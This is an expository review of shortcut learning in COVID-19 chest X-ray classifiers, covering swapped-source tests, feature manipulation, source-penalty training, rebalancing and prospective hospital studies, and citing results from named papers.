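### What an external test can and cannot show

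Dhont and colleagues ran an external test on Valencian images, and Tartaglione and colleagues ran a similar one on networks trained with the Cohen repository. ResNet-18 classified all 15 held-out Cohen images correctly, but on CORDA, a dataset from Turin, it labelled most patients "COVID-19", with a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.20. COVID-Net labelled almost none of them "COVID-19", with a sensitivity of 0.12 and a specificity of 0.98. Both networks had a balanced accuracy of about 0.55 on CORDA. The University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) reports evidence that multiple hospitals had deployed COVID-Net, although it is unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

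The best-known external test is by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset was modelled on those used in early studies that reported success, with 408 COVID-19 images from the Cohen repository and 112,120 negatives from the NIH archive. Their second had 1,596 COVID-19 images from the Valencian image bank and 96,270 negatives from PadChest, which comes from a hospital in the same region. They trained DenseNet-121 on the first dataset and tested it on held-out images from both. Its predictive performance fell by half on the second dataset, presumably measured as the amount by which its AUC exceeded 0.5.

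A network trained on the second dataset also did well on internal tests and badly on external ones. DeGrave and colleagues had expected it to do better, because all the dataset's images came from one region. But the dataset was at least as confounded as the first, since every positive image still came from one collection and every negative image from another. The positives came from several hospitals and the negatives from only one, and the two collections covered different periods.

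Performance can drop on external images for reasons other than shortcuts. The Cohen repository may contain mostly cases with obvious pneumonia, whereas the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests and included patients whose X-rays might look normal. Even a network that had learned to recognise COVID-19 pneumonia would miss those patients. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting a Valencian image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Performance still dropped, as it did when they used simpler models. These checks make shortcuts the most plausible explanation by ruling out alternatives, but researchers can't easily rule out every difference between two groups of patients.

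A network can also pass an external test without recognising the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to identify a patient's sex or the scanning position could still do so on images from new sources. If sicker patients are X-rayed from the front at both the training and external sources, a classifier that relies on scanning position will look accurate on images from both.

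A shortcut can also keep working because of which images are chosen for the test. Teixeira and colleagues trained lungs-only networks on COVID-19 images from some sources and tested them on COVID-19 images from others, but, as they acknowledge, both the training and test sets contained RSNA negatives. They reached an AUC of 0.90 and concluded that their networks were identifying the disease and not the source. However, a network that had learned to label RSNA images "negative" would have been right about those images in either set.

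Bassi and Attux (2022), in *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*, took the test images for all three classes (COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal) from new sources. Their network classified 118 of the 150 images correctly with only the lungs visible, and a network without lung segmentation classified 111 correctly. The difference is too small to establish that masking helped. The COVID-19 test images all came from Hannover and the others from CheXpert, so the source still predicted whether an image showed COVID-19.

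### Swapping the sources

Bassi and Attux also point out that Maguolo and Nanni's test does not show whether a network would still rely on the source if the disease were visible. The swapped-source test leaves the disease visible and uses the source of the training positives for the test negatives, and vice versa. A network that recognises the disease should still do reasonably well, while one that recognises the source should do worse than chance.

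Dhont and colleagues made two mixed datasets from COVIDx and BIMCV, each with the positives of one and the negatives of the other. They trained VGG19 on whole images, with positives from COVIDx and negatives from BIMCV. On held-out images from the same sources, its precision was 1.00 and its sensitivity 0.94. On the swapped test set, with positives from BIMCV and negatives from COVIDx, these fell to 0.10 and 0.05. VGG19 detected only 15 of the 300 COVID-19 images and wrongly labelled about 135 negatives as positive, for an accuracy of 30%. The other three networks had sensitivities between 0.04 and 0.08.

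In the opposite direction, the models were trained on BIMCV positives and COVIDx negatives. After the swap, they gave false positives for between about 284 and all 300 of the Valencian negatives, as calculated from their precision of 0.30 to 0.44. Their sensitivity of 0.42 to 0.80 makes the effect look weaker than in the first direction, but VGG19's accuracy was even lower, at 22%.

All of these experiments use the same Valencian test images, so we can compare how VGG19 labelled them after each kind of training. The counts in the table are calculated from Dhont and colleagues' rounded precision and sensitivity, so they may be off by several images.

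| VGG19's training images | Valencian positives labelled "COVID-19" (of 300) | Valencian negatives labelled "COVID-19" (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes from BIMCV | 213 | 83 |
| Both classes from COVIDx | 132 | 104 |
| Positives from BIMCV, negatives from COVIDx | 297 | 294 |
| Positives from COVIDx, negatives from BIMCV | 15 | 0 or 1 |

When BIMCV had supplied only positives in training, VGG19 labelled almost every Valencian image "COVID-19". When BIMCV had supplied only negatives, it labelled almost none of them "COVID-19". The patients and the severity of their disease were the same in every row, so only the training can explain the difference. VGG19 did learn to separate the two classes to some extent when both came from BIMCV. Across the four networks trained that way, precision was 0.65 to 0.76 and sensitivity 0.59 to 0.71. (The abstract gives 0.72 as the highest precision, but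 the full results list 0.74 for ResNet50 and 0.76 for DenseNet201.)

The second row is an ordinary external test, and VGG19's accuracy there was about 55%. From that figure alone, we could not tell whether it had learned a shortcut or whether Valencia's patients were simply harder to diagnose. The swap is stronger evidence because it pushes accuracy well below 50%. The reason is clear if we write balanced accuracy in terms of the false-alarm rate, the share of negatives that a network labels positive:

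$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{sensitivity} - \text{false-alarm rate})$$

If the signs of disease are too faint for a network to detect, it will label positives and negatives "COVID-19" at about the same rate and score about 50%, whatever threshold is used for that label. To score well below 50%, it must label negatives "COVID-19" more often than positives, so it must be using a feature whose association with COVID-19 is reversed in the test.

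Differences in severity could in principle explain this result, but only in one direction. BIMCV's positives probably include mild cases without visible pneumonia, and COVIDx's negatives include patients with other kinds of pneumonia, so a network that looked for cloudy lungs might flag more of the negatives. Severity cannot explain the other direction, in which the test set no longer included the mild cases and VGG19 still wrongly flagged nearly all the Valencian negatives.

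The swap was complete only for BIMCV, because COVIDx's positives and negatives come from different collections. A network trained on COVIDx positives had therefore never seen an RSNA image before the swapped test. This may be why VGG19 mislabelled fewer than half of the RSNA negatives in the first direction but missed 95% of the BIMCV positives. Dhont and colleagues did not run the swap on lungs-only images, so we do not know whether networks restricted to the lungs would have reversed their answers as completely.

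### Which features the networks used

A swap can show that a network relies on the source, but not which features identify the source. DeGrave and colleagues looked for those features in three ways, including with heatmaps. The heatmaps often highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, which are letters that label the left or right side of the body. These markers differed in style between the Cohen repository and the NIH archive.

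They also trained a second kind of network to alter negative images until they looked like positive ones, and the reverse. This network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, so the images contained signs of disease that a classifier could learn. It also added or removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the borders. DenseNet-121 usually gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis.

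Finally, they changed individual features by hand. When they swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image, DenseNet-121's estimate of the odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had as large an effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to be in the Cohen repository, raised the estimated odds about 700-fold.

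Such a change shows directly that a feature affects the diagnosis, which a heatmap does not. But the figures come from single images or pairs, so we can't tell from them how often markers or shoulders decided the outcome. Joseph Janizek, one of the paper's authors, told the Allen School that a system can appear to behave well on a few X-rays and that problems become clear only over many. Removing the markers might not have helped either, since Dhont and colleagues' networks did about as well on COVIDx when everything outside the lungs was black.

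## Whether preprocessing, retraining or single-hospital data removes the source signal

Suppose that every COVID-19 image in a training set comes from source A and every other image from source B, as in Narin and colleagues' dataset:

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 50 | 0 |
| No COVID-19 | 0 | 50 |

"This image shows COVID-19" and "this image comes from A" are then true of exactly the same 50 images. A network would give the same answers on these images whichever rule it learned, and training corrects a network only when its answers are wrong. The network will therefore probably learn whichever rule is easier. Choosing between the rules requires information from outside the data, such as the knowledge that pneumonia is in the lungs.

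In this dataset, any sign of pneumonia that separates the two classes also separates source A from source B. A method that alters the images, or a network's internal representation of them, until the source can't be predicted from them must therefore erase that sign too.

A short formula shows what happens in less extreme cases. Take a score that depends on the source only through the diagnosis. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of COVID-19 images in the two sources, $m_A$ and $m_B$ the average scores in each source, and $m_+$ and $m_-$ the average scores with and without COVID-19. Then

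$$m_A - m_B = (p_A - p_B)(m_+ - m_-)$$

Hiding the source requires the left side to be zero. In the table above, $p_A - p_B$ is 1, so $m_+$ and $m_-$ must be equal and the score no longer separates the classes on average. The same holds whenever $p_A$ and $p_B$ differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for datasets in which all four cells contain images. If an attribute is associated with the diagnosis, hiding it completely from linear classifiers either prevents them from diagnosing or leaves the attribute detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

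Adding 50 images without COVID-19 from source A lowers the accuracy of the rule "from A means COVID-19" from 100% to 67%, because the rule mislabels all of them. A network can now learn the disease by comparing patients with and without it under the same conditions within A. It still might not, because recognising B is enough to identify half of the negatives. Tartaglione and colleagues' mixed training set had this structure, and their network did little better than chance on the Turin patients. Without COVID-19 images from B, nobody can check whether the network would recognise the disease there.

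### Preprocessing and source penalties

Equalising contrast, cropping and removing everything but the lungs all left networks able to recognise the source. Some researchers have nevertheless judged such preprocessing by the classifier's diagnostic accuracy. Prajapati, Raj and colleagues (2021), in *Explanatory Analysis and Rectification of the Pitfalls in COVID-19 Datasets*, combined lung segmentation with contrast and brightness correction and reached 90.47% accuracy in distinguishing COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal images. But all their COVID-19 images came from one hospital in Brescia, and all the others came from CheXpert and RSNA. The test images came from the same three sources, so the accuracy could have been just as high if the preprocessing had removed no source information.

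Robinson, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, instead penalised a network for keeping information about the source. They passed each image through a pretrained network, whose filters they left unchanged, and trained a small network to compress its output into 64 numbers. Two classifiers then used those numbers, one to predict the diagnosis and the other to predict which of COVIDx's five sources the image came from. Training adjusted the small network to minimise

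$$L_{\text{diagnosis}} - \lambda L_{\text{source}}$$

where each $L$ measures a classifier's error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The minus sign rewards the small network for making the source hard to predict. After each pass through the data, Robinson and colleagues retrained the source classifier until it stopped improving. Otherwise a high source error might only have meant that the classifier was poorly trained.

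In their version of COVIDx, an image's source almost determined whether it was labelled COVID-19. RSNA supplied all 8,851 normal images and 6,012 of the 6,040 pneumonia images, but none of the 421 COVID-19 images. The other 28 pneumonia images were the only negatives that shared a source with any positive. For the external test, they used 31,530 X-rays from a Chinese consortium. The table shows the AUCs for whole images without and with the penalty.

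| Pretrained network | Diagnosis, internal | Source | Diagnosis, external |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, trained on older chest X-rays | 0.97 → 0.90 | 0.94 → 0.56 | 0.55 → 0.68 |
| DenseNet-121, trained on photographs | 0.96 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.57 | 0.64 → 0.73 |
| COVID-Net | 0.96 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.53 | 0.59 → 0.67 |

The penalty made the source almost unrecognisable, lowered the internal AUC and raised the external one. It also worked better than preprocessing alone, which used lungs-only images with equalised contrast and gave external AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. Adding the penalty to preprocessed images did not always help. With COVID-Net, the external AUC fell from 0.63 to 0.62, although Robinson and colleagues write that the penalty improved results in all cases.

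These figures do not show that the penalty improved COVID-19 detection. Each diagnosis AUC is an average of three, one for each class against the other two. Because RSNA supplied both normal and pneumonia images, a network could learn to tell healthy lungs from pneumonia without using the source, which the penalty would not prevent. On the Chinese images, a network that did this perfectly but could not tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia would average about 0.88, well above the best external result of 0.73. In Robinson and colleagues' plots of the 64 numbers, COVID-19 and other pneumonia also become harder to separate under the penalty, as expected when the source predicts almost perfectly which of the two an image shows.

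### What a few counterexamples can do

The remedies work better when the training data include at least some images of the rare combinations of diagnosis and shortcut. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several remedies on CheXpert, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex. They chose the training images so that sex predicted the diagnosis in 95% of them, then reversed the association in the test set.

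| Training method | AUC on the reversed test |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.46 |
| Penalty of the kind Robinson and colleagues used | 0.64 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 |
| Rebalancing with a different penalty | 0.85 |

Rebalancing repeats images from the rare cells until they are as common as the others. It almost matched the best result, but a simple classifier could still infer the patient's sex 67% of the time from the features meant for the diagnosis, compared with 85% after standard training and 54% with the best combination. A network can therefore stop depending on a shortcut even though its features still contain information about it.

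Rebalancing by repeating images cannot work when a combination of source and diagnosis has no images to repeat. Müller and Berens tested associations only up to 98%. They also studied one known attribute with two values, whereas sources can differ in many ways at once. They warn that a network may switch to a different shortcut when one is removed.

### Large pretrained models

Many groups now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a huge number of images. Its output, called an embedding, serves as the input for smaller classifiers. If the embedding preserves information about the source dataset, a classifier trained on confounded data can still use it, even though the foundation model was pretrained on much more than one small dataset.

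He et al. tried to erase information about whether a patient had a chest tube from the embeddings of RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays, while preserving signs of a collapsed lung. They used 19,237 images from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Standard erasure, which makes the average embedding the same with and without a tube, lowered a linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. When they equalised the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, the AUC was 0.865.

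The second method preserves more information about the diagnosis because it removes only differences between patients who have the same diagnosis. Neither method hid the tube completely. More flexible classifiers that were also given the diagnosis still detected the tube with an AUC of about 0.77, down from 0.87. The second method needs images for all four combinations of tube and collapsed lung, and only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung. In a dataset like Narin and colleagues', where all patients with the same diagnosis come from one source, there would be no differences between sources for it to remove.

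He and colleagues studied a chest tube, not the source dataset, so their numbers do not directly measure how well erasure would work against confounding by source. There is little reason to think that newer networks avoid the problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a DenseNet-161 could identify almost perfectly which of four large collections an X-ray came from, as Dack and Dai also found. The same study found no network design that performed consistently well across collections, according to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. For brain scans, the title of *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) states that the scanning site can be recovered from a model's output even before pretraining.

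### Fine-tuning at a new hospital

Another option is to accept that a network depends on its sources and adapt it to each new source. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, first measured how poorly a ResNet50 performed without adaptation. They used only pneumonia patients as negatives, left out the X-rays of the Guangzhou children, and cropped the images around the lungs.

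| Training sources (COVID-19 / pneumonia) | AUC, same sources | AUC, new sources |
|---|---|---|
| Hannover / NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| BIMCV / PadChest | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The perfect score comes from only 30 test images. The second row uses the same two collections as DeGrave and colleagues' second dataset. The same team prepared both collections, which may be why the network did somewhat better on new sources, but source and diagnosis were still completely confounded.

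Ben Ahmed and colleagues then fine-tuned a network by continuing its training on 80 COVID-19 images from BIMCV and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert, two datasets it had not seen before. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on BIMCV images and from 12% to 94% on CheXpert images.

As before, each class in the 160 new images comes from a single source, with the positives from Valencia and the negatives from Stanford. The higher accuracies therefore may not reflect successful adaptation, because the network could have learned to recognise the source. Ben Ahmed and colleagues checked heatmaps, found them inconclusive, and acknowledged that they could not rule out shortcuts. A fairer trial would take both classes from the hospital that intends to use the network. Even then, success would apply only to that hospital, and the next one would have to collect and label its own images.

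### Training on both classes from the same hospitals

In *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, Castiglioni, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained ten ResNet-50 networks on 250 patients with COVID-19 and 250 without, with both groups from the same two hospitals in Lombardy, and averaged the networks' predictions. The AUC was 0.89 in cross-validation and 0.81 on an independent set of 110 later patients, of whom the networks classified 88 (80%) correctly. Two radiologists who saw the same 110 images without clinical information detected 64% of the COVID-19 cases, while the networks detected 80% at similar specificity.

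Castiglioni and colleagues reported 80% accuracy with the same type of network that had reached 98% in Narin and colleagues' study, which suggests that differences between sources had inflated the early scores. Zhang and colleagues' and Dhont and colleagues' single-source results also suggest this. But the gap doesn't measure the inflation, because the patients differed too. Castiglioni and colleagues' test patients had all arrived at an emergency department with suspected COVID-19, so those with and without the disease were harder to tell apart than Narin and colleagues' adults with COVID-19 and healthy children.

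The training data also contained shortcuts. At the hospital in Monza, both classes came from March 2020 and staff X-rayed everyone at the bedside, but at the second hospital, the 115 positives came from early 2020 and the 115 negatives from the same weeks of 2019. There, 87 of the positives had bedside X-rays and 99 of the negatives had upright ones. A rule that labelled every bedside image at that hospital "COVID-19" and every other image negative would have been right 81% of the time.

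Castiglioni and colleagues argue that this did not affect the test, since the networks classified most of the negative patients correctly even though all the images were taken at the bedside. The 0.81 is more credible than the 0.89 because the networks could not use the year or the scanning position to separate the test patients. However, these patients all came from Monza in the week after the training period, so the result does not show how well the networks would do at a third hospital. Monza also used two X-ray machines. Ben Ahmed and colleagues point out that a hospital may reserve one machine for its COVID-19 ward, and a network could then use the machine to predict the diagnosis.

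### Use in twelve hospitals

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance*, tested a classifier on new patients as they arrived at 12 hospitals in Minnesota. They had trained the classifier, a DenseNet-121, on 38,508 images from the same hospital group and 9,592 public images, after removing everything but the lungs from each image.

| Test images | Origin of the two classes | AUC |
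|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | different collections | above 0.95 |
| Minnesota, July 2020 | same hospitals and month | 0.80 |
| Indiana University | same hospitals, but negatives from 2019 and positives from 2020 | 0.76 |
| Emory University | same hospitals and months | 0.72 |
| Minnesota, live use, January to March 2021 | same hospitals and months | 0.70 |

The classifier appeared to perform very well only when the positive and negative images came from different collections, a result Sun and colleagues call unrealistic. Its training data had a related fault, because all the Minnesota positives dated from March to June 2020 and all the negatives from October 2016 to early March 2020. The date therefore predicted the diagnosis even within one hospital group, which comparing only hospital with label would not have revealed.

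Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop from above 0.95 to 0.70. The live test excluded patients whose infection was already confirmed when they were X-rayed. Patients with severe COVID-19 received higher scores than those with mild or moderate disease, many of whom may have had little for any classifier to detect on an X-ray.
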